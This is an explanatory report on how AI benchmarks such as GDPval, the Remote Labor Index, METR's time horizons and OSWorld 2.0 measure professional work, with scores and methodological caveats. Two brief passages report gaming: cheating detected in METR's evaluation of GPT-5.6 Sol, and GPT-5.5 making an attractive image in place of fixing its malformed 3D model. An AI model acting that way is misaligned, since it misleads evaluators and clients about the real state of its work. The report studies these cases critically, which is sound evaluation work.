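Unlike the graders in GDPval, the evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's, which could make them harder on the AI. They also spend much less time on each comparison, about 11 minutes on average. They agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Nearly every AI deliverable failed in 2025, and evaluators who rejected everything without checking the work would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

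The automation rate counts a $50 project and a $10,000 project equally, so the index also reports the total price of the projects an AI completes. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, mostly cheap ones worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the price of all the projects.

Another measure, autoflation, is the percentage fall in the total cost of the projects if the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI, does each one. Suppose three projects cost $100, $300 and $600, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9 percent, although the automation rate is 33 percent. This calculation assumes the client knows in advance which projects the AI will get right. A real client would also have to pay for the AI's failed attempts.

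### Remote Labor Index results since October 2025

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (best in July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the last three results. News reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1 percent on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would still have been 14.6 percent. Both developers now list 15.8 percent.

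In October 2025, the most common faults were poor quality, which affected 46 percent of deliverables, and missing parts, which affected 36 percent. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In some architecture projects, the house looked different from one view to the next.

Some of the rise since then comes from the harness. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, where a task needed it, a powerful graphics processor. A separate AI critic inspected each deliverable, and the model revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 per project for the original tests. By July the limit had risen to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word it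 reads or writes. The increase from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore compares the best available setups at each date, and only part of it is due to better models.

If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower because the researchers set the budget so that most attempts would finish within it.

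With only 240 projects, luck also affects the scores. Fable 5's margin of error is about 4.6 points either way, by a standard calculation. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's 18-project lead over Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain by chance.

Scale Labs' leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the July figure probably understates what AI can do now. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra suggest improvement in computer-aided design, one of the fields in the Remote Labor Index. Astra scored 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, a test of that skill, and Fable 5 scored 67.5 percent, although the Claude models took a modified version. But a good score on a design benchmark doesn't guarantee that a client would accept the finished project.

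### Why the same model does so well on one test and so badly on the other

One Remote Labor Index project shows most of the differences. A client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (rectangular) stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone. The freelancer had to work from a reference photo with a table of specifications and deliver a new 3D model of the ring and photorealistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

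Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models. But on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept the work.

GDPval includes a few occupations that might produce something like the ring, such as mechanical engineers, but many of its tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has far more animation, architecture, 3D design and audio work. In 2025, AI's successes on the index were often in report writing, code for interactive charts, logos or simple audio editing. Reports and charts are similar to GDPval's office work, so the two tests agree more than their headline scores suggest.

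A model can write a report or build a spreadsheet largely by producing text and code. But to make a ring, it has to build a shape, look at it from several angles, notice what is wrong and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their own work, especially in architecture, game development and other visual projects. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of fixing its malformed 3D model.

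GDPval's requests include nearly everything the worker needs to know. Expert graders rated 89 percent of the public tasks as well specified, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of professional work. To test how much the detail helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions.

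Missing information probably explains less of the gap than this experiment suggests, because Mazeika and colleagues also made sure their briefs and files were sufficient to complete the work. The difference is how much the worker has to decide. Another project on the index is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The animator gets a complete brief but only a recorded voiceover to work from, and has to invent every scene.

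**Preference and acceptance.** GDPval graders compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's and decide which is better. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's, and one serious flaw, such as a file that won't open, is enough to fail a project. An AI could win a GDPval comparison with work that no client would accept if the professional's version were worse.

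Most of the gap between GPT-5's results on GDPval and on the index has to come from differences in the work itself rather than from a stricter standard on the index, although the two groups of graders may also mean different things by "acceptable". If about 29 percent of GPT-5's losing deliverables on GDPval were unfit for use, and everything that won or tied was usable, then more than 80 percent of its work there was good enough to use. On the index, the same model completed 1.7 percent of projects. Replacing GDPval's rule with an acceptance test would therefore have widened the gap.

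Both percentages depend on which work the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of how much of the economy AI can automate. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, since they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most. They test models in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 percent.

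Changes in scores on one fixed set of work are easier to interpret. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5 on both tests, so the improvement wasn't confined to documents and slides.

### What a GDPval-AA rating measures

GDPval's own method is slow and expensive because experts must spend many hours grading each new model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. Its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* describes two main changes. Every model works in the same harness, with web access and a command line for running programs. The scores are Elo ratings, a system from chess, calculated from blind comparisons between pairs of deliverables.

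In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra's Elo rating was about 45 points below that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of GDPval-AA. An Elo rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it rises more when the beaten opponent is stronger. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and Sol's 45-point lead means its work would beat Astra's about 56 percent of the time.

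That result is surprising because Astra beat Sol on most of the firm's other tests. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may have stopped too early, or left out checks and finishing touches that the judges valued.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the ratings have no human reference point, so they can't show how far any model is from a professional. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis's list with a rating of 1890, but the ratings could be the same whether all the models did worse than a competent accountant or all did better.

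The Remote Labor Index also has an Elo rating that includes human work in the comparison, with the freelancers' level set at 1,000. Manus scored 509 in October 2025, 491 points below the freelancers, which implies odds of about 17 to 1 against evaluators preferring its work to theirs. An Elo rating is especially useful on a test that most models fail, because evaluators can still judge which of two failed attempts is closer to what the client wanted. In the first ratings, newer models generally ranked above older ones, even though no agent could complete more than 2.5 percent of the projects.

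Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among its additional evaluations, outside the firm's main index. The index uses newer tests for office work, including one with multi-week projects.

### Whether GDPval gains predict use at work

Outsiders judge the AI's work in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's graders work in the relevant occupation but didn't assign the task, and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators have to imagine a client. Workers who rated AI output on their own tasks would know things that a brief leaves out, such as which mistakes their manager will notice.

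People's choice of which model to use is an indirect version of that judgment. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines whether business users chose the company's most advanced models more often for the kinds of work where those models had improved on GDPval. For GPT-5.6 they tended to, but the correlation across 19 types of department was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

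A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in GDPval gains account for about 12 percent of the variation in usage growth, and with only 19 departments, the correlation could be due to chance. OpenAI's researchers say that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't account for everything that affects it. A legal department might not increase its usage when it gets a better model because it can't share client files, while an engineering department might adopt the model quickly because its staff enjoy trying new tools.

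### Work that neither test includes

Both tests leave out physical work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Even for the occupations it includes, it covers only some of the work. For registered nurses, customer service representatives and supervisors of police officers, it covers the documents and other files they produce, but not tasks such as calming a patient or managing a difficult officer.

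In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the AI gets one brief and submits one final product, and the client never asks for changes. In paid work, the client for the ring might look at the first images and ask for a smaller stone and a thinner band. Part of a jewelry designer's skill is asking about such things before starting. OpenAI says that Astra asks questions when the answer could change the result, but good questions don't count toward the score in either test.

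Both tests also leave out teamwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs such as project management because they require working with other people. GDPval includes project management specialists, but not communication between individuals, which takes up much of a project manager's day. Mazeika and colleagues warn that an AI could score 100 percent on their index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index excludes.

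Finally, nobody in either test has to answer for the result. An accountant who signs a set of accounts may have to defend them a year later, and a freelancer whose files turn out to be faulty has to fix them or lose the client. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. An evaluator likewise gives the final verdict on the ring project before a jeweler has tried to make the ring.

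## Measuring how long a task AI can finish alone

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how often an AI's work is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can get before an AI tends to fail. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50 percent. The leading model of 2019 had a time horizon of two seconds. In November 2026, METR's newest measurements put GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

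### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.), which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30. A computer scores all the tasks.

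METR first measures how long people take to do each task. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them the same instructions as the AI and asks them to work quickly. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The original paper used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

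An AI agent then tries each task several times. The original paper used about eight attempts per task, and METR now uses six. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the agent succeeds by reaching a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

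- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.
- β (beta) is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50 percent. METR finds the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures, then reads the 80 percent horizon off the same curve. Unlike Epoch AI, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which gives the result a human reference point.

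### What GPT-5's two published figures imply

METR's first estimates for GPT-5, in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The curve has only two unknowns, so these two points determine all of it. The first gives h = 137 minutes. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so at 25 minutes β(log h − log t) has to equal log 4. With natural logarithms,

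β = log 4 / (log 137 − log 25) = 1.386 / 1.701 = 0.815

The horizon for any other success rate is 137 minutes divided by the odds of success raised to the power 1/β. For 95 percent, the odds are 19 to 1, so with β = 0.815 the horizon is 137 / 19^(1/0.815), or about 3.7 minutes.

| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 26% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
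| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |

Only the 50 and 80 percent rows are METR's. The others show how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises, but the last two are too uncertain to use as measurements. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, why it gives no 99 percent figure. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also ruin the estimate. If the scoring program were wrong on two tasks in every hundred, a perfect agent would score 98 percent and would have no 99 percent horizon.

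The choice of curve also affects the estimates. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5's 99 percent horizon would be about 2 minutes, four times as long as the logistic curve gives. However, the half-life model also puts the 80 percent horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's figure of 25.

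For all the models in the original paper, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking every result, though it still allows one failure in five.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes a person. People often read them as how long an AI can run by itself, which METR says is wrong. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. If an agent runs for ten hours on something a person could do in one, that is not evidence that it can do tasks that take a person ten hours.

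A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you remember the earlier ones.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

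METR times people who are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested AI on real problems from METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code. The AI's results fitted the contractors' times. A task that METR would rate at two hours could therefore take an experienced insider 7 to 24 minutes, so METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or freelancer. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of an established employee's work.

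### From two seconds to 16 hours

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
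| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

GPT-2's figure comes from the original paper. The next four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026 that expanded the test set from 170 to 228 tasks. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. In March, METR corrected an error in its calculations, so its current figures may differ slightly from January's.

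In the original paper, the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95 percent interval: 166 to 240 days). In the January revision, the rate for the whole period was almost the same, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.4 if it doubles every 207 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days, so a forecast depends heavily on which years the forecaster treats as typical.

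Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but only 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though it was failing on harder tasks than GPT-4. The drop in repeated actions suggests that part of the growth in time horizons comes from agents recovering from their mistakes, which matters more in tasks with more steps.

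By early 2026, the benchmark was nearly saturated, meaning that it had too few hard tasks left to tell strong models apart. For this reason, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote of Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, "I don't take the specific number literally" (Cotra, 2026). The upper end of the interval for that estimate is more than 12 times the lower end.

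Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually finishes and some that it usually doesn't. If an agent finishes nearly everything, the data don't show clearly where its success rate falls to 50 percent, and horizons of 20 hours and 60 hours fit about equally well. One more success or failure among the five longest tasks can then change the estimate greatly. The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

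### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its response on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the abilities that public models would need to speed up AI research. Earlier that month, a heavily redacted METR study had suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

METR's update keeps the time horizon but adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Results on tasks with checkable answers continue the earlier trend. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including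 GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

This is faster than most earlier forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated in 2025 that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after Astra's release in September, a model would reach one working month in the spring of 2027. However, the new tasks may differ in difficulty from the old ones, so the figures from before and after November aren't strictly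 comparable.

Results on the open-ended tasks were very different. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is the job of METR's own researchers. The researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test-design result would be easier to interpret alongside the share of human proposals that METR's staff find useful, since researchers also throw out many of their own ideas.

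These results matter because developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to show. The original horizon tasks all had automatic scoring, so they came from the area where training works best. A one-week horizon is therefore good evidence of how a model handles long, checkable software tasks, but weak evidence of how it would handle a researcher's week, which also includes deciding which tasks are worth doing.

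Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist soon to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." One reason is that hard tasks keep running out. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep building new ones as models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models will reach the end of a task set that extends to four times the current horizon in about seven months.

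Timing people on longer tasks also takes far more work. Suppose METR wanted three successful human attempts at each of 30 tasks that take a week. At 40 hours per attempt, this would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, compared with 2,529 hours for every human attempt in the original paper. The real total would be higher because some attempts would fail. In the original paper, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Estimating the times instead would take less work, but any error in the estimates directly changes the horizon. If a task that METR rates at 40 hours takes 20, an agent that finishes it gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it completed.

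Automatic scoring also becomes less useful. A program can test whether code runs 30 times faster, but only a person who knows the field can judge whether a proposed experiment is worth running, and experts disagree. METR also has reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which occurred in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A full evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, and METR skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

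*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to predict how long tasks would take people from how well models do on them. That could avoid the need for a separate human study for every benchmark. But it would also weaken the time horizon's main advantage, because a scale based partly on AI results is less useful for comparing AI with people.

### Did too few tasks drive the trend?

Critics of the 2025 estimates pointed out that the best models' horizons were then rising from about one hour to about four, and that METR's set had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60 percent of the tasks that took people one to two hours but none of the six that took two to four, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Descriptions of many tasks were also public. A developer who trained a model on similar problems, even for ordinary commercial reasons, could help it solve one or two more tasks, which would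 raise its horizon considerably.

The critics have a strong case about individual models. METR's own revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, mainly because the tasks changed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found similar weaknesses in the human times. METR averages only the successful attempts, although a failed attempt after several hours suggests that a task is longer than the successes imply. Including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

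The trend holds up much better. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. Kwa and colleagues had explained that if the set happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between an early model's horizon and a later one's stays about right. The replies to the critics also cited the six years of data before 2025 and similar growth on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects, Kwa and colleagues found an even shorter doubling time of around 70 days, though they used rougher estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

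One METR researcher also argued that the exponential trend does not come from the choice of a logistic curve. Other curves that relate success to task length give much the same result, because each mainly estimates the task length at which an agent goes from usually succeeding to usually failing.

The estimated growth rate would still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

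A deeper problem is that each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute tasks, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, is much harder.

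GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of one hour are near opposite ends of the flat stretch, so measuring by task length somewhat exaggerates the improvement between them. The growth since then is harder to dismiss, because the horizon has kept doubling even though difficulty now rises faster with task length. If a 4-minute task is nearly as hard for AI as a 25-minute one, GPT-5's true 95 percent horizon could be even shorter than the 3.7 minutes that the logistic curve gives.

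### Horizons in other fields and workplaces

METR has estimated horizons in fields beyond software and found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. With a gap of three orders of magnitude, an AI with a 16-hour horizon in one field would have a horizon of about one minute in another. Ord points out that AI still fails at some simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve quickly, while it quickly completes other tasks that would take people extremely long. The estimates for other fields are also less certain than those for software. *BRIDGE* argues that these estimates rely on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark and on strong assumptions about task structure, which are harder to defend for varied, open-ended work such as GDPval's.

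The largest reported gap is between METR's tasks and daily work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for research. Naam's ratios imply 80 percent horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with 26.7 hours, which makes the forecasts look more than 100 times too high.

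But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement, and it is probably too high. If Astra's working week is a 50 percent horizon, and the usual ratio of four to six between the 50 and 80 percent horizons still applies, its 80 percent horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours, at least 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Some of this gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfill, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. But impossible requests would have to be very common to explain such a large gap, and much of it probably comes from how tidy METR's tasks are.

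The Remote Labor Index gives a more basic reason to doubt that human time is a good guide to difficulty. AI succeeds less often on METR's tasks as the time a human needs rises, but its success rate on the index shows no such decline. This may be partly because AI fails nearly all of the index's projects. If an agent completes 3 percent of the short projects, its success rate on the long ones can be at most 3 percentage points lower, and a real decline would be easy to miss with so few successes.

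The kind of work probably matters as well. METR's tasks come mostly from a few related technical fields, where longer tasks tend to have more steps of a familiar sort. The freelance projects range from logos to architecture, and their hours depend partly on how much drawing or modeling a person has to do by hand. An AI might complete a set of interactive charts that took someone 20 hours but fail at a two-hour animation. The type of project may therefore be more useful to know than its length.

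Claude Opus 4.6's results show how poorly a time horizon measured on one set of tasks can predict performance on another. Its 50 percent horizon on METR's tasks is about 12 hours. On the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, it completed 4.2 percent of all projects. If human time measured difficulty equally well on both tests, it should have completed about half of the projects near the median length.

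## Checking whether separate skills add up to connected work

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's original time-horizon tasks all give an AI one self-contained assignment at a time. But much of a job is connected work, which spans several tools, people or days and whose steps depend on one another and on context. An AI could have each of the separate skills a job requires and still be unable to combine them. A bookkeeper, for example, has to read receipts, fill in forms and write polite emails in the right order for the right client, and remember on Thursday what the client asked for on Monday.

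### Signs of connected work

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer, one of which is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guide to claims, find the right amounts in a pile of receipts and match them to emails and bank records. The employee details it needs appear only in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email changes what it has to claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain.

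None of these steps is especially hard, but the agent can fail the whole task by forgetting one requirement from the guide or never looking at the inbox again. Most office jobs involve the same demands, and an observer can check whether the AI meets each one without knowing how it works.

| What the job demands | What an observer can check |
|---|---|
| Keeping context over days | Does the AI follow last week's instruction without a reminder? Does it know what it has already ordered or sent? |
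| Moving between programs | Do names, dates and amounts match in every program it used? |
| Noticing its own errors | Does it find mistakes before anyone else does, and report those it can't fix? |
| Dealing with other people | Does it ask when something important is missing? Does it resist bad advice? |
| Choosing what to do next | Does it find useful work when nobody gives it instructions, and drop a plan that no longer makes sense? |

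Counting how often a person has to step in also helps. If two agents deliver equally good reports but one needed six corrections, only the other is close to doing the job alone.

### OSWorld 2.0

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, compared with about two minutes in the first version of the benchmark. To give every agent the same conditions, the researchers built their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts. At the end, scoring software checks the files and accounts against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. An AI judge decides about 12 percent of the total score, on matters such as whether an email suits its context.

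This produces two results. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint, and the completion rate counts only tasks in which everything is right. The best results for four models in June 2026 were:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |

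Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on an updated version of the older, shorter test, so clicking buttons and reading menus were not its weakness. Running it on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per attempted task, or roughly $350 per completed task.

Completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. In the failed attempts, agents usually handled individual actions well, but they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They did worst when a task depended on information missing from the instructions. Recovering from mistakes and fixing them made up less than 7 percent of every model's activity.

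OpenAI reported a score of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on part of the benchmark, which is probably a partial score rather than a completion rate. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent in the same comparison. That is a plausible improvement on GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5 percent, but it would be an extraordinary one on GPT-5.5's completion rate of 13 percent. If so, Astra could be leaving a large share of the tasks unfinished.

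Differences between harnesses also make scores harder to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and notes that the main official results typically come from agents that work only through the screen. A command line can replace an hour of clicking through files with a few lines of code, so an agent that has one may score higher without having a better model.

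### Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench

More than 250 industry experts helped build *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which has over 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields. Agents use real software on Windows and Linux computers, through both the screen and the command line. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), programs and AI judges grade the work by comparing the finished files with reference answers that the agents can't see.

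In June, agents fully passed less than 1 percent of the tasks in the hardest tier, on average. Astra's reported score is 59.3 percent. These figures can't show how much agents improved over the summer, because the first is an average over many systems and covers only the hardest tasks. An average score can also be much higher than a full-pass rate. *AgentTime* (2026) explains that each task earns a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit, and only a 1 counts as a full pass. An agent that did 60 percent of the work on every task would have an average score of 60 percent and a full-pass rate of zero.

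*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether agents can complete business tasks that span several applications. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, whose software connects such applications, and they based the tasks on patterns they saw among its customers. A task might involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The agent has to work out how to communicate with each application, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the correct data ended up in the right places.

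The public version has 600 tasks, 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. *AssetForge* (2026) reports that the official score counts only tasks that the agent completes in full on its first attempt. The best models scored below 10 percent in April, and Astra reportedly scored 41.4 percent in September. If both figures follow the official rule, the best score rose at least fourfold in five months. This is stronger evidence of progress in connected work than Astra's higher scores on the other two tests, where much of the score may come from partial credit.

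### How agents deal with people

People play only a small part in these benchmarks. In OSWorld 2.0, six of the 108 tasks depend on knowing when to ask the user something, and in ten, circumstances change during the work. The expense claim is in both groups, so an agent could fail all of these tasks and still complete more than 85 percent of the benchmark.

*XYEval* (2026) tests one part of this by adding misleading suggestions from the user to existing benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 89 percent on the original version of τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers. With the misleading suggestions, Opus 4.8 fell to 79 percent and GPT-5.5 to 69 percent. The original scores did not show this difference, which would matter a great deal to a company whose customers are often wrong about what is broken. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher with misleading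 suggestions on a difficult programming benchmark.

Newer models may be better at asking questions. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything. The newer model, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that Astra can ask a good question but not how often it does.

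### Messy tasks and whole-work scoring

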